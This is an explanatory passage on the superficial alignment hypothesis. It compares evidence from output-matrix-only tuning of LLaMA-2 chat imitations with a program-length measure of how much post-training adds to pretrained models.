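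Partial tuning is part of the argument from few parameters. If a model becomes a good assistant while most of its layers keep their pretrained weights, those frozen layers must already compute most of what an assistant needs, and training only has to bring it out. On this reading, it doesn't matter much that tuning any of several sets of layers works, since training may be able to bring out the same ability from many places.

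The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much the computation changes. A network might have one part that adds two numbers, another that multiplies them, and a single weight that determines which result it outputs. Changing that weight would alter the answer to almost every question. Similarly, training only the bottom layer changes the input to every frozen layer above it.

A supporter of the hypothesis can accept all this, because the network could already multiply. But training a small set of parameters can also add something new. ROME changes one matrix to make a model output a falsehood that it didn't learn in pretraining, and a whole transformer layer has room for much more. Tuning a few layers could therefore succeed either by bringing out an old ability or by teaching a new one, and only tests of what the pretrained model could already do can tell which happened.

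Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial effects of alignment from deeper ones. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can learn by changing only its output matrix, which affects the choice of each token but not the processing before it. They trained the output matrix of pretrained LLaMA-2 models to imitate the token probabilities of the corresponding chat models.

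| Test | Model | Pretrained | New output matrix | Chat model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 0.53 |
| | 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 0.62 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| | 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 7B | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 13B | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

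Changing only the output matrix was enough to stop the harmful answers. The resulting model's predictions also matched the chat model's almost perfectly for about the first ten tokens of an answer, and less well after that. A change in the opening words may therefore have been enough to produce many of the refusals.

Training only the output matrix didn't recover the whole gain in mathematics. In one example, the model copied the chat model's orderly style and worked out the three parts of a bill correctly, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that alignment is partly superficial and partly deeper. LISA's fixed-layer control also trained the output matrix, and training that matrix alone can evidently produce much of the effect of supervised tuning, at least when there is a chat model to imitate.

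Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this definition because they see no reason why superficial knowledge should have to be readable from the last hidden state by a single matrix. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the pretrained model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

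Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use them. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, all of which count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise be complex. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, so the experiments give upper limits on it.

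Some of those limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised OLMo3-32B's GSM8K accuracy from below 30 percent to 72.2 percent. For instruction following, the models needed a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach the best IFEval scores found.

By this standard, even a few layers contain a lot of information. The 202 million weights in one layer of LLaMA-2-7B take up about 3.2 billion bits at 16 bits each, roughly 300 times as much as those IFEval programs. Instead of storing the weights, a program can contain the training data and repeat the training when it runs. Its length is then almost the same whether it trains one layer or all of them, so the number of trained layers barely affects how superficial the change is.

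The program lengths don't confirm the hypothesis either. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best scores that any program reached from the pretrained weights were 58.4 percent on GSM8K and 49.6 percent on IFEval, compared with 82.8 and 70.5 percent from the developers' fully post-trained version. Part of this gap may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both benchmarks, and a better search might find programs that close the rest.
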